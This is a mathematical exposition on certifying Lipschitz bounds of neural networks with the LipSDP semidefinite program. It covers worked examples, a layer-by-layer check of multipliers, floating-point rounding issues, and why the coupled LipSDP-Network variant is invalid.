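The identity also implies that the program always has a solution for larger networks. Summing the identity over all neurons and multiplying by $\|W^1\|^2$ shows that $T=\|W^1\|^2\frac{\beta}{\beta-\alpha}I$ and $\rho=\beta^2\|W^0\|^2\|W^1\|^2$ satisfy the LMI. This $\rho$ is the square of the norm product, so the optimal bound for one hidden layer is never worse than the norm product.

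The LMI bound can be much better than the norm product, as the example from the previous section shows. In that example, $W^0=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, $W^1=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ and the activation is ReLU. The norm product is 16 and the Lipschitz constant is 4. The LMI splits into two one-neuron problems, with optimal multipliers $t_1=1$ and $t_2=16$. Both require $\rho\ge16$, so the certified bound is $\sqrt{\rho}=4$, the exact value. If both neurons share one multiplier, the best choice is $t=8.5$, which gives a bound of 8.5.

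### Two neurons that partly cancel

In the next example two neurons receive the same input and the output is their difference:

$$f(x)=\varphi(x+b_1)-\varphi(x+b_2),\qquad W^0=\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^1=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both weight matrices have largest singular value $\sqrt2$, so for slope bounds $[0,1]$ the norm product is 2. With $T=tI$, the LMI reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho&t&t\\ t&1-2t&-1\\ t&-1&1-2t\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

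Test it first with the vector $(0,1,-1)$, in which the two neurons change in opposite directions. The quadratic form has the value $4-4t$, so feasibility needs $t\ge1$. Every vector orthogonal to this one has the form $(u,s,s)$, and the matrix produces no cross terms between the two kinds. For $(u,s,s)$ the form is

$$-\rho u^2+4t\,us-4t\,s^2,$$

which is non-positive for all $u$ and $s$ exactly when $\rho\ge t$. The best choice is $t=1$, with $\rho=1$ and $L=1$, half the norm product. Separate multipliers for the two neurons cannot improve on this. If the neurons have slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$, the gain is $|s_1-s_2|$, which reaches 1 at slopes 1 and 0, and no solution of the LMI can certify less than the formal Lipschitz constant.

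Pauli, Koch and colleagues use a network of this type, $\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$, which approximates the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ with an error of at most 0.0843. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, and the LMI certifies a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Now let the slope bounds be $[\alpha,1]$, as for a leaky ReLU. The condition $t\ge1$ stays the same, since neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ enters the lower right block. For the vectors $(u,s,s)$ the form becomes

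$$-(\rho+4\alpha t)u^2+4(1+\alpha)t\,us-4t\,s^2 ,$$

and it is non-positive exactly when

$$\rho\ge(1+\alpha)^2t-4\alpha t=(1-\alpha)^2t .$$

With $t=1$ the bound is $L=1-\alpha$. Both neurons pass on at least the fraction $\alpha$ of any input change, and that common part cancels in the output. A leaky ReLU with $\gamma=0.1$ gives 0.9, whereas the looser interval $[0,1]$ gives 1. At $\alpha=1$ the activation is affine, so $f$ is constant and the formula correctly gives 0.

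For fixed weights, a positive lower slope can lower the Lipschitz bound but cannot raise it. However, the choice of activation also affects the weights that training produces. Fazlyab and colleagues trained ReLU and leaky ReLU networks of the same shape on MNIST until both reached 97% test accuracy, and the leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz bounds.

For general slope bounds $[\alpha,\beta]$, the same calculation gives $L=\beta-\alpha$, so a negative lower slope raises the bound. For GELU the bound is about 1.258. The network attains it when $b_1=\sqrt2$ and $b_2=-\sqrt2$, because the slope of $f$ at $x=0$ is then $1.129-(-0.129)$. Using the correct upper slope 1.129 but keeping $\alpha=0$, as the 2019 definition requires, would give 1.129 for this network, about 10% below its true Lipschitz constant.

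## Extending the inequality to several layers and checking a solution

As before, each neuron in a network with several hidden layers gives one quadratic constraint, and the S-procedure adds these constraints together. Each constraint involves only the differences at one layer and the layer before it, so the resulting matrix is block tridiagonal. This structure lets anyone check a proposed certificate one layer at a time, without a semidefinite solver.

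### Stacking the layers

The compact form $B\mathbf x=\varphi(A\mathbf x+b)$ that Fazlyab and colleagues use for the hidden part of a network works with the stacked vector $\mathbf x=(x^0,x^1,\dots,x^\ell)$. Its two matrices are

$$A=[\,\mathcal W\;\;0\,],\qquad B=[\,0\;\;I\,],$$

where $\mathcal W$ is the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $W^0,\dots,W^{\ell-1}$. The zero block in $A$ has one column for each neuron in the last hidden layer, and the zero block in $B$ has one column for each network input.

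$A$ applies each layer's weights, and $B$ removes the network input from $\mathbf x$, leaving the activations. So $A\mathbf x+b$ lists the inputs to all neurons, and $B\mathbf x$ lists their outputs.

Let $T_k$ be the diagonal matrix of multipliers for hidden layer $k$, and let $T$ be the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $T_1,\dots,T_\ell$. The multi-layer LMI is

$$M(\rho,T)=(\alpha+\beta)\bigl(A^\top TB+B^\top TA\bigr)-2\alpha\beta\,A^\top TA-2\,B^\top TB+H^\top H-\rho\,E^\top E\preceq0 ,$$

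where $E=[\,I\;\;0\;\cdots\;0\,]$ picks the network input out of $\mathbf x$ and $H=[\,0\;\cdots\;0\;\;W^\ell\,]$ applies the output weights to the last hidden layer. If some $\rho$ and some diagonal $T$ with non-negative entries satisfy it, then $\sqrt\rho$ is a certified bound.

The one-layer proof still works when $(\Delta x,\Delta x^1)$ is replaced by $\Delta\mathbf x$, the difference between two stacked vectors. The terms containing $T$ again give the weighted sum of all neurons' constraints, and the last two terms give $\|\Delta f\|^2-\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$.

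For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, $M$ has 1,284 rows and the semidefinite program has 501 unknowns.

### The block-tridiagonal pattern

With two hidden layers and slope bounds $[0,1]$, multiplying out gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho I&W^{0\top}T_1&0\\ T_1W^0&-2T_1&W^{1\top}T_2\\ 0&T_2W^1&-2T_2+W^{2\top}W^2\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

The corner blocks are zero because no constraint contains both $\Delta x$ and $\Delta x^2$. With more layers, each layer still has a block on the diagonal and shares an off-diagonal block only with its neighbours, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal.

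Now divide by $-\rho$ and write $\Lambda_k=T_k/\rho$:

$$\begin{bmatrix}I&-W^{0\top}\Lambda_1&0\\ -\Lambda_1W^0&2\Lambda_1&-W^{1\top}\Lambda_2\\ 0&-\Lambda_2W^1&2\Lambda_2-\tfrac1\rho W^{2\top}W^2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

In this form, $\rho$ appears only in the last block. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) uses an equivalent version in which a Schur complement moves the output weights into an extra block row. This makes the inequality linear in $\rho$ again, as a solver requires.

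### Eliminating one layer at a time

The terms of the quadratic form that contain the input difference are

$$\|\Delta x\|^2-2\,\Delta x^\top W^{0\top}\Lambda_1\Delta x^1=\|\Delta x-W^{0\top}\Lambda_1\Delta x^1\|^2-(\Delta x^1)^\top\Lambda_1W^0W^{0\top}\Lambda_1\Delta x^1 .$$

Some $\Delta x$ makes the square vanish, so the form is non-negative everywhere exactly when the rest of it is. This removes the first block row and changes the next diagonal block from $2\Lambda_1$ to $2\Lambda_1-\Lambda_1W^0W^{0\top}\Lambda_1$. Repeating the step for each layer gives the recursion

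$$S_0=I,\qquad S_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW^{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}\Lambda_k\quad(k=1,\dots,\ell).$$

If every $S_k$ is positive definite, the remaining condition is $S_\ell-\frac1\rho W^{\ell\top}W^\ell\succeq0$. The smallest $\rho$ that satisfies it is

$$\rho=\lambda_{\max}\bigl(W^\ell S_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ denotes the largest eigenvalue. The multipliers $\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_\ell$ certify this $\rho$.

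Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) prove in *ECLipsE* that the elimination is exact, meaning that the strict form of the large inequality holds if and only if all the small ones do. (Their multipliers are twice the $\Lambda_k$ here, and they use the recursion to choose the multipliers rather than to check them.) They advise computing $\rho$ directly rather than its reciprocal, because solving for the reciprocal requires inverting $W^{\ell\top}W^\ell$, which is singular whenever the last hidden layer has more neurons than the network has outputs.

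The matrices $S_k$ also have a meaning of their own. For any two inputs,

$$\|\Delta x\|^2\ \ge\ (\Delta x^1)^\top S_1\,\Delta x^1\ \ge\ \cdots\ \ge\ (\Delta x^\ell)^\top S_\ell\,\Delta x^\ell\ \ge\ \tfrac1\rho\|\Delta f\|^2 .$$

Each $S_k$ defines a squared distance at layer $k$ that never grows from one layer to the next. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, start from such a chain of distances. They treat the layers as time steps of a dynamical system, introduce an unknown matrix $X_k$ for the distance at each layer, and require one small LMI per layer. They prove that these small LMIs give the same optimal bound as the single large LMI. For given multipliers and the same scaling, $S_k$ is the largest matrix that can serve as $X_k$.

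A check of proposed multipliers needs only the weights, the slope bounds and the matrices $\Lambda_k$. For slope bounds $[0,1]$ it runs as follows.

1. Compute the Cholesky factorisation $S_{k-1}=CC^\top$, with $C$ lower triangular. It exists exactly when $S_{k-1}$ is positive definite, so reject the multipliers if it fails.
2. Solve $CY=W^{(k-1)\top}$ for $Y$. Then $W^{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}=Y^\top Y$, which gives $S_k$.
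3. After the last hidden layer, factorise $S_\ell$, solve the same kind of system with $W^\ell$, and take the largest eigenvalue of $Y^\top Y$ as $\rho$.

For the MNIST network above, the check requires five factorisations of 100-by-100 matrices and one eigenvalue of a 10-by-10 matrix. It is valid even if the multipliers came from a faulty solver or a guess. The signs of the multipliers need no separate test, since $S_k$ is positive definite only if every entry of $\Lambda_k$ is positive.

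Syed and Hu point out that the norm product corresponds to a valid choice of multipliers, in which $\Lambda_k$ is the identity divided by $\|W^0\|^2\cdots\|W^{k-1}\|^2$. The optimal LMI bound is therefore never worse than the norm product, for any number of layers.

### A network with two hidden layers

Take the two-neuron difference network from the previous section and pass its output through one more activation:

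$$W^0=\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^1=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^2=1,$$

with slope bounds $[0,1]$. The norm product is $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2\cdot1=2$. Try $\Lambda_1=0.9\,I$ and $\Lambda_2=0.9$. The first step gives

$$S_1=1.8\,I-0.81\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.99&-0.81\\-0.81&0.99\end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 0.18 for the vector $(1,1)$ and 1.8 for $(1,-1)$. Both are positive. Since $W^1$ points along $(1,-1)$, which has squared length 2,

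$$W^1S_1^{-1}W^{1\top}=\frac{2}{1.8}\approx1.111,\qquad S_2=1.8-0.81\cdot1.111=0.9,\qquad\rho=\frac1{0.9}\approx1.111 .$$

The certified bound is $L\approx1.054$.

If $a$ replaces 0.9 in both places, the eigenvalues of $S_1$ are $2a(1-a)$ and $2a$, and $\rho=1/a$. This is valid for every $a$ between 0 and 1, and $L$ tends to 1 as $a$ tends to 1. No certificate can prove a bound below 1, because with slopes $s_1,s_2$ in the first layer and $s_3$ in the second, the gain is $|s_3(s_1-s_2)|$, which reaches 1.

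At $a=1$ the recursion breaks off, because $S_1$ has the eigenvalue 0 and no inverse. The LMI itself still holds there. Writing $u$ for the input difference, $p$ and $q$ for the differences in the first hidden layer and $r$ for the difference in the second, the quadratic form at $\rho=1$ is

$$(u-p-q)^2+(p-q-r)^2 ,$$

which is never negative. So $L=1$ has a proof, although the Cholesky check can only approach it.

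The multipliers corresponding to the norm product are $\Lambda_1=\frac12I$ and $\Lambda_2=\frac14$. Running the recursion on them gives $\rho=8/3$ and $L\approx1.633$, already well below 2. It is therefore worth recomputing $\rho$ from the multipliers even when a value is supplied with them.

### When the solver's multipliers fail the check

The singular matrix at $a=1$ is typical. At the smallest feasible $\rho$, the large matrix always has a zero eigenvalue, since otherwise one could lower $\rho$ further. A numerical solver stops within some tolerance of this boundary, so the multipliers it returns often violate the inequality slightly.

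The obvious repair is to keep the multipliers $T$ and raise $\rho$ until the inequality holds. This can fail. Suppose a solver returns $T_1=0.999\,I$, $T_2=1$ and $\rho=1$ for the example network. At $(u,p,q,r)=(0,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$ the quadratic form of $-M$ is

$$2\cdot0.999\,(p^2+q^2)-2(p-q)r+r^2=0.999-2+1=-0.001 .$$

$\rho$ multiplies only $u^2$, which is zero here, so no value of $\rho$ makes the certificate valid. If $\Lambda$ is kept fixed instead, the recursion with $\Lambda_1=0.999\,I$ and $\Lambda_2=1$ passes and gives $\rho\approx1.001$. In terms of $T$, this raises the multipliers together with $\rho$.

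That repair also fails for other errors. With $\Lambda_1=1.001\,I$ and $\Lambda_2=1$, the matrix $S_1$ has an eigenvalue of about $-0.002$, which changing $\rho$ cannot correct because $S_1$ does not contain $\rho$. The multipliers have to be reduced first. Multiplying both by 0.998 makes $S_1$ positive definite, and the recursion then gives $\rho\approx1.001$ and $L\approx1.0005$.

Shrinking can always be made to work, because of the way Syed and Hu rewrite the condition on $S_k$. For a $\Lambda_k$ with positive entries, $S_k$ is positive definite exactly when

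$$\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12\,W^{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}$$

is. Small multipliers have large inverses, so a small enough $\Lambda_k$ passes whatever the earlier layers look like.

One common factor for all layers may not be enough, however. With $\Lambda_1=0.9\,I$ and $\Lambda_2=1.8$, $S_2$ is zero, and it stays zero if both multipliers shrink by the same factor. Later layers have to shrink more. A simple rule is to multiply $\Lambda_k$ by $s^k$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Then $S_k=s^kR_k$, where $R_0=I$ and

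$$R_k=2\Lambda_k-s\,\Lambda_kW^{k-1}R_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}\Lambda_k .$$

As $s$ tends to zero, $R_k$ tends to $2\Lambda_k$, so some $s$ always works if all multipliers are positive. Before the repair, one replaces any zero or slightly negative multiplier with a small positive number. In the example, $s=2/3$ is the best choice and gives $\rho=1.875$. This bound is valid but poor, as expected with multipliers so far off. For the tiny violations that solvers usually leave, $s$ can stay very close to 1 and the bound hardly changes.

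### From a numerical check to a proof

A Cholesky factorisation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic has rounding errors, so its success does not by itself prove that a matrix is positive definite, though few people would doubt the result when the smallest eigenvalue is comfortably positive. Mathematicians who use semidefinite programs to prove theorems have faced the same problem. *Three-point bounds for sphere packing* (2022) notes that numerical solutions generally come without precise estimates of the round-off error, so a rigorous bound needs a proof that an exact solution exists.

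Their problem is harder than this one because the unknown matrices in such programs usually have to satisfy linear equations exactly, and rounding an approximate solution breaks those equations. LipSDP has no such equations, so one can round the multipliers to any convenient positive numbers, treat those as exact, and verify a single inequality. The shrinking step has already given that inequality some slack.

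The closest precedent is a program analysis paper, *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015), which takes candidate multipliers from a solver and checks that a weighted sum of known matrices is positive definite. The method replaces every number with a small interval that contains the true value, adds the matrices in interval arithmetic, and computes a factorisation $LDL^\top$ with $D$ diagonal. If every interval on the diagonal of $D$ lies above zero, the matrix is positive definite. The paper notes that such a test confirms only matrices that are definite "enough", and that standard libraries cannot even confirm that the zero matrix is semidefinite. The LMI at its exact optimum would fail for the same reason, so a rigorous certificate has to use a Lipschitz bound slightly above the optimum.

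*Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) first measures the slack, using binary search to find a large $\lambda$ for which $X-\lambda I$ still has a Cholesky factorisation. It then converts the computed factor to rational numbers, which gives an exact matrix with a proven lower bound on its eigenvalues. *On the minimum density of monotone subwords* (2024) multiplies the Cholesky factor by a large number $D$ (here $10^6$) and rounds it to integers. The product of this integer matrix and its transpose is positive semidefinite, whatever errors the factor contained. The VSDP software in *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) computes an approximate eigenvalue decomposition, bounds its error with directed rounding or interval arithmetic, and applies Weyl's theorem that a perturbation moves no eigenvalue by more than the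 perturbation's norm.

Exact rational arithmetic is also possible in principle, because every floating-point number is a fraction and the $LDL^\top$ factorisation needs no square roots. But the fractions get longer with every step, so this is slow for all but small networks.

The last step of the recursion requires a largest eigenvalue, which is usually found by power iteration, that is, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiably robust networks, warns that power iteration converges from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz bound and overstates the robustness. Gram iteration approaches the value from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix $G$ by $G^\top G$, which squares the singular values, and then takes the matching root of the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The result is never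 smaller than the largest singular value of the original matrix. For an LMI certificate, it is simpler to raise $\rho$ slightly above the computed eigenvalue and verify that $\rho I-W^\ell S_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}$ is positive definite, by the same method as for the other matrices.

These errors can invalidate a certificate. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the code of a published certifier based on the norm product in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those of the last, which leaves a ReLU network's function essentially unchanged. A bug in the handling of small weights then made the certifier compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small, and it reported 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust to perturbations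 of length 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Separately from the bug, floating-point rounding made the certifier return a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 for networks with very small weights. Their replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and computes in exact rational numbers. It too is based on the norm product, so it does not check LMI multipliers.

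### The network that runs in floating point

Even a flawless check proves the bound only for a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that no finite Lipschitz bound $L$ holds for the rounded network, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

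The overestimate in a certified bound does not always absorb such small errors. Murray tested the verified certifier described two paragraphs above and found false certificates for all three image classifiers tried, at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. Those radii have no practical importance, and a search at the radii for which the networks were designed found no false certificate among the test images.

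An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a bias of $10^6$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and a compensating bias at the output. The two cancel almost completely in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large intermediate values cause large rounding errors. Accuracy hardly changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, however, the search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same happened for 370 images on a CIFAR-10 network with the same modification. The attack works because biases do not affect the certified bound. They do not appear in the LMI either, so an LMI certificate cannot detect the same manipulation.

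Murray's remedy keeps the real-arithmetic bound and adds a separate term for rounding. If $\hat f$ is the network as executed and its output differs from $f$ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in the region of interest, then for any two inputs in that region

$$\|\hat f(x)-\hat f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|+2\delta .$$

This inequality does not depend on how $L$ was computed, so $L$ can be an LMI bound or the norm product. The main work is to bound $\delta$ and rule out overflow. Murray's theory does both for activations that involve no rounding, such as ReLU, but not for tanh or the sigmoid. On the networks tested, accounting for rounding removed few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements in higher precision recovered most of those lost.

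The rounding term matters more when $L$ is tighter. The tighter bound certifies additional inputs whose margins were too small for the looser bound, and these inputs have the least room for rounding error.

### Different slopes, other norms and convolutions

The recursion carries over to slope bounds that differ from neuron to neuron. Let $D_\alpha^k$ and $D_\beta^k$ be the diagonal matrices of lower and upper slopes in hidden layer $k$, and set $D^k=D_\alpha^k+D_\beta^k$. Xu and Sivaranjani derive the general version in their 2025 paper. In the notation used here, it is

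$$S_k=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kD^kW^{k-1}S_{k-1}^{-1}W^{(k-1)\top}D^k\Lambda_k+P_k,\qquad P_k=2W^{k\top}D_\alpha^{k+1}D_\beta^{k+1}\Lambda_{k+1}W^k,$$

with $S_0=I+P_0$ and $P_\ell=0$. The formula for $\rho$ stays the same. The new term $P_k$ contains the multipliers of the next layer, which complicates choosing them in sequence but not checking them. For leaky ReLU it is positive semidefinite and helps. For GELU, with its negative lower slope, it works against the certificate. Shrinking $\Lambda_k$ by $s^k$ still repairs any set of positive multipliers. The narrower slope intervals that hold when the inputs stay within a limited region enter through the same formula.

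If every activation in the example network is a leaky ReLU with lower slope 0.1, then $T_1=I$ and $T_2=10/9$ satisfy the LMI with $\rho=0.81$, so $L=0.9$. This again equals the formal Lipschitz constant, since $s_1-s_2$ can now be at most 0.9.

Using weighted Euclidean norms changes only the first and last steps of the recursion. For slope bounds $[0,1]$, the recursion certifies $\Delta f^\top Q\,\Delta f\le\rho\,\Delta x^\top R\,\Delta x$ if it starts from $S_0=R$ and $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Q^{1/2}W^\ell S_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}Q^{1/2}$. The output weight matrix $W^\ell$ also enters only at the last step, so the same multipliers give a separate bound for each output. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $W^\ell S_\ell^{-1}W^{\ell\top}$ is a certified $\rho$ for output $i$ alone.

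The bound $L$ must be converted for norms that are not quadratic. If the input perturbation is bounded in the maximum norm, for example because no pixel may change by more than a set amount, then $\|\Delta x\|\le\sqrt{n_0}\,\|\Delta x\|_\infty$ for $n_0$ inputs, so $\sqrt{n_0}\,L$ is a valid bound. For MNIST this multiplies the bound by 28. Fazlyab and colleagues give the general factor as $n^{1/p-1/q}$ for the $q$-norm at the input and the $p$-norm at the output, where $p\le2\le q$ and the network has $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. With $n_0$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the factor is $m^{1/p-1/2}\,n_0^{1/2-1/q}$.

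Convolutional layers fit the LMI without any new theory, because a convolution is a linear map and so has a matrix. For a kernel $(a,b,c)$ that slides along a signal of length four, with zeros beyond the ends, the matrix is

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}b&c&0&0\\a&b&c&0\\0&a&b&c\\0&0&a&b\end{bmatrix}.$$

Average pooling is also linear, so it can be multiplied into the next layer's weights. Max pooling is not an elementwise activation, so it needs its own constraint.

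The difficulty is the size of the matrices. A layer that applies 16 kernels of three by three pixels to a 28-by-28 image has 12,544 neurons. Its weight matrix has at most nine non-zero entries per row, but the inverse of $S_1$ is in general dense, with 157 million entries, or about 1.3 gigabytes in double precision. In experiments by Pauli and colleagues on purely convolutional networks, LipSDP ran into memory problems on the larger ones. Their method describes each convolution by a small system of recurrence equations and uses the same multipliers at every image position. This requires far less computation, but they note that the unrolled matrix can give a tighter bound, since it allows a separate multiplier for every pixel and accounts for the image's edges.

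## Choosing the multipliers, and a choice that is invalid

Many multiplier matrices $T$ satisfy the LMI, and some certify a much smaller $\rho$ than others. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three families of $T$ for the solver to search. The largest includes matrices with non-zero off-diagonal entries, and certificates that use those entries are invalid.

| Variant | Form of $T$ | Multipliers for five hidden layers of 100 neurons | Valid |
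|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP-Layer | $T_k=\lambda_kI$, one number per layer | 5 | yes |
| LipSDP-Neuron | any non-negative diagonal matrix | 500 | yes |
| LipSDP-Network | diagonal matrix plus one term per pair of neurons | 125,250 | no |

The earlier sections used the middle variant, LipSDP-Neuron.

### One multiplier per layer or one per neuron

A network with two neurons that do not interact shows the difference between the first two variants. Let

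$$f(x)=\bigl(0.1\,\varphi(10x_1),\ \varphi(x_2)\bigr),\qquad W^0=\begin{bmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^1=\begin{bmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

with slope bounds $[0,1]$. The norm product is 10. The LMI splits into two one-neuron problems, which require

$$\rho\ge\frac{100\,t_1^2}{2t_1-0.01}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho\ge\frac{t_2^2}{2t_2-1}.$$

With separate multipliers, the best choice is $t_1=0.01$ and $t_2=1$. Both conditions then become $\rho\ge1$, so the certified bound is 1, which is exact for ReLU. If both neurons share one multiplier $t$, the second condition requires $t>0.5$. Above 0.5, the first right-hand side grows with $t$, while the second falls until $t=1$. The smallest $\rho$ that satisfies both conditions is therefore where the two sides are equal, at $t=0.505$. This gives $\rho=25.5025$ and a certified bound of 5.05.

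With factors $c$ and $1/c$ in place of 10 and 0.1, where $c\ge1$, the norm product is $c$, LipSDP-Layer gives $(c+1/c)/2$, and LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1. For large $c$, the LipSDP-Layer bound is slightly more than half the norm product.

For a network with one hidden layer and slope bounds $[0,1]$, the Lipschitz bound from a single multiplier is at least half the norm product $\|W^0\|\|W^1\|$. With a single multiplier, the LMI uses only the sum of the neurons' constraints, $\Delta\varphi^\top(\Delta v-\Delta\varphi)\ge0$. This inequality confines $\Delta\varphi$ to a ball that has the segment from 0 to $\Delta v$ as a diameter, and the ball contains the point $\frac12(\Delta v+\|\Delta v\|u)$ for every unit vector $u$. Let $\Delta x$ be in the direction that $W^0$ stretches most, and let $u$ be a unit vector in the direction that $W^1$ stretches most. For at least one choice of the sign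 of $u$, the output change has length at least $\frac12\|W^0\|\|W^1\|\|\Delta x\|$. Repeating the argument at each layer shows that with $\ell$ hidden layers, LipSDP-Layer cannot improve on the norm product by more than a factor of $2^\ell$.

The per-neuron variant does better because its multipliers can compensate for any rescaling between layers. For ReLU, the factors 10 and 0.1 in the example cancel, so $f$ is $(\varphi(x_1),\varphi(x_2))$. With identity weights, the optimal multipliers are $T=I$. As shown for one hidden layer, rescaling by a diagonal matrix $R$ turns $T$ into $RTR$. Here $R=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,1)$, so $RTR=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$, the multipliers found above. The same substitution works at every layer of a deeper network. But $RTR$ is generally not a multiple of the identity, even if $T$ is, so LipSDP-Layer can give different bounds for the same function.

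The layer variant saves computing time, but by less than a factor of two in the 2019 timings on networks with one hidden layer.

### Why coupling neurons seemed valid

All neurons in the network apply the same function $\varphi$. At a single network input, let neurons $i$ and $j$ have inputs $v_i$ and $v_j$ and outputs $\varphi_i$ and $\varphi_j$. The points $(v_i,\varphi_i)$ and $(v_j,\varphi_j)$ lie on one graph, so the chord between them has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

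$$\bigl(\varphi_i-\varphi_j-\alpha(v_i-v_j)\bigr)\bigl(\beta(v_i-v_j)-(\varphi_i-\varphi_j)\bigr)\ge0 .$$

This is true for every pair, and it relates neurons that the diagonal constraints treat separately. LipSDP-Network gives each pair its own multiplier $\lambda_{ij}\ge0$. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector, the multiplier matrix becomes

$$T=\sum_i\lambda_{ii}\,e_ie_i^\top+\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top .$$

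A Lipschitz certificate, however, compares two network inputs. For that purpose the inequality would have to hold for differences across the two inputs:

$$\bigl(\Delta\varphi_i-\Delta\varphi_j-\alpha(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)\bigr)\bigl(\beta(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)-(\Delta\varphi_i-\Delta\varphi_j)\bigr)\ge0 .$$

The inequality does not always hold. Suppose the inputs of two ReLU neurons both rise by 1, the first from 0 to 1 and the second from $-1$ to 0. Then $\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j=0$, but only the first output changes, so $\Delta\varphi_i-\Delta\varphi_j=1$ and the left-hand side is $1\cdot(0-1)=-1$. The inequality would force two neurons with equal input changes to have equal output changes, which is false whenever one of them is on a steeper part of the graph.

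Fazlyab and colleagues fix one of the two network inputs and define a shifted activation for each neuron, $\tilde\varphi_i(\delta)=\varphi(v_i+\delta)-\varphi(v_i)$. Every shifted activation passes through the origin and has the same slope bounds as $\varphi$, so the chord from the origin to $(\Delta v_i,\Delta\varphi_i)$ correctly gives the usual constraint for a single neuron. The proof then wrongly applies a lemma that requires all neurons to share one function. The lemma doesn't apply because the shifted activations of neurons $i$ and $j$ generally differ when $v_i\ne v_j$, and a line from a point on one graph to a point on the other can have any slope.

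Increasing the diagonal multipliers does not fix the error. In the ReLU example, one neuron has slope 1 and the other has slope 0, so both single-neuron constraints hold with equality and add zero to the sum, whatever their multipliers. If all other neurons stay fixed, the quadratic form equals $-2\lambda_{ij}$. So for ReLU, every matrix in the family with a positive coupling multiplier violates the constraint for some pair of inputs.

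### The published counterexamples

Pauli, Koch and colleagues published two counterexamples. The first is the tanh network close to a cosine described earlier, whose steepest slope is about 0.93. Its weights are

$$W^0=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W^1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For $T$ they choose only the coupling term,

$$T=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

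Both neurons receive the same input change, so $W^{0\top}T=0$. The output weights satisfy $W^{1\top}W^1=T$. The LMI for one hidden layer then becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho&0\\0&-T\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

Since $T$ is positive semidefinite, this holds for every positive $\rho$. The coupled program would therefore wrongly certify an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant for a function whose slope is nearly that of a cosine. Deleting the off-diagonal entries of $T$ leaves $T=I$, the best diagonal choice, which certifies the correct bound of 1.

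The second counterexample disproves the lemma directly, without a network around the neurons. Let two ReLU neurons have inputs $x=(0,1)$ in one case and $y=(-1.5,0)$ in the other. The differences are $\Delta v=(1.5,1)$ and $\Delta\varphi=(0,1)$. With the same $T$ and slope bounds $[0,1]$, the quadratic form is

$$2\,\Delta v^\top T\,\Delta\varphi-2\,\Delta\varphi^\top T\,\Delta\varphi=2\cdot0.5\cdot(-1)-2\cdot(-1)^2=-3 .$$

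The preprint prints $-2$, which would be the value for $y=(-1,0)$. The lemma fails in either case, because it requires a non-negative value.

### Which of the 2019 results survive

Both theorems in the LipSDP paper hold if $T$ is diagonal, because the proof then needs only the single-neuron constraints. The theorems therefore apply to LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, which use a diagonal $T$, and to the experiments with these variants: the comparison with earlier methods on MNIST networks with five hidden layers, the bounds for a 100-layer network split into smaller networks, and the timings of the two variants.

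The lemma for coupled multipliers must be discarded, along with LipSDP-Network and its ranking as the most accurate variant. Fazlyab and colleagues also plotted LipSDP-Network's bound for a random network with 100 hidden neurons as they coupled more pairs of neurons. Those bounds are not certificates, but the measured growth in computing time is still valid.

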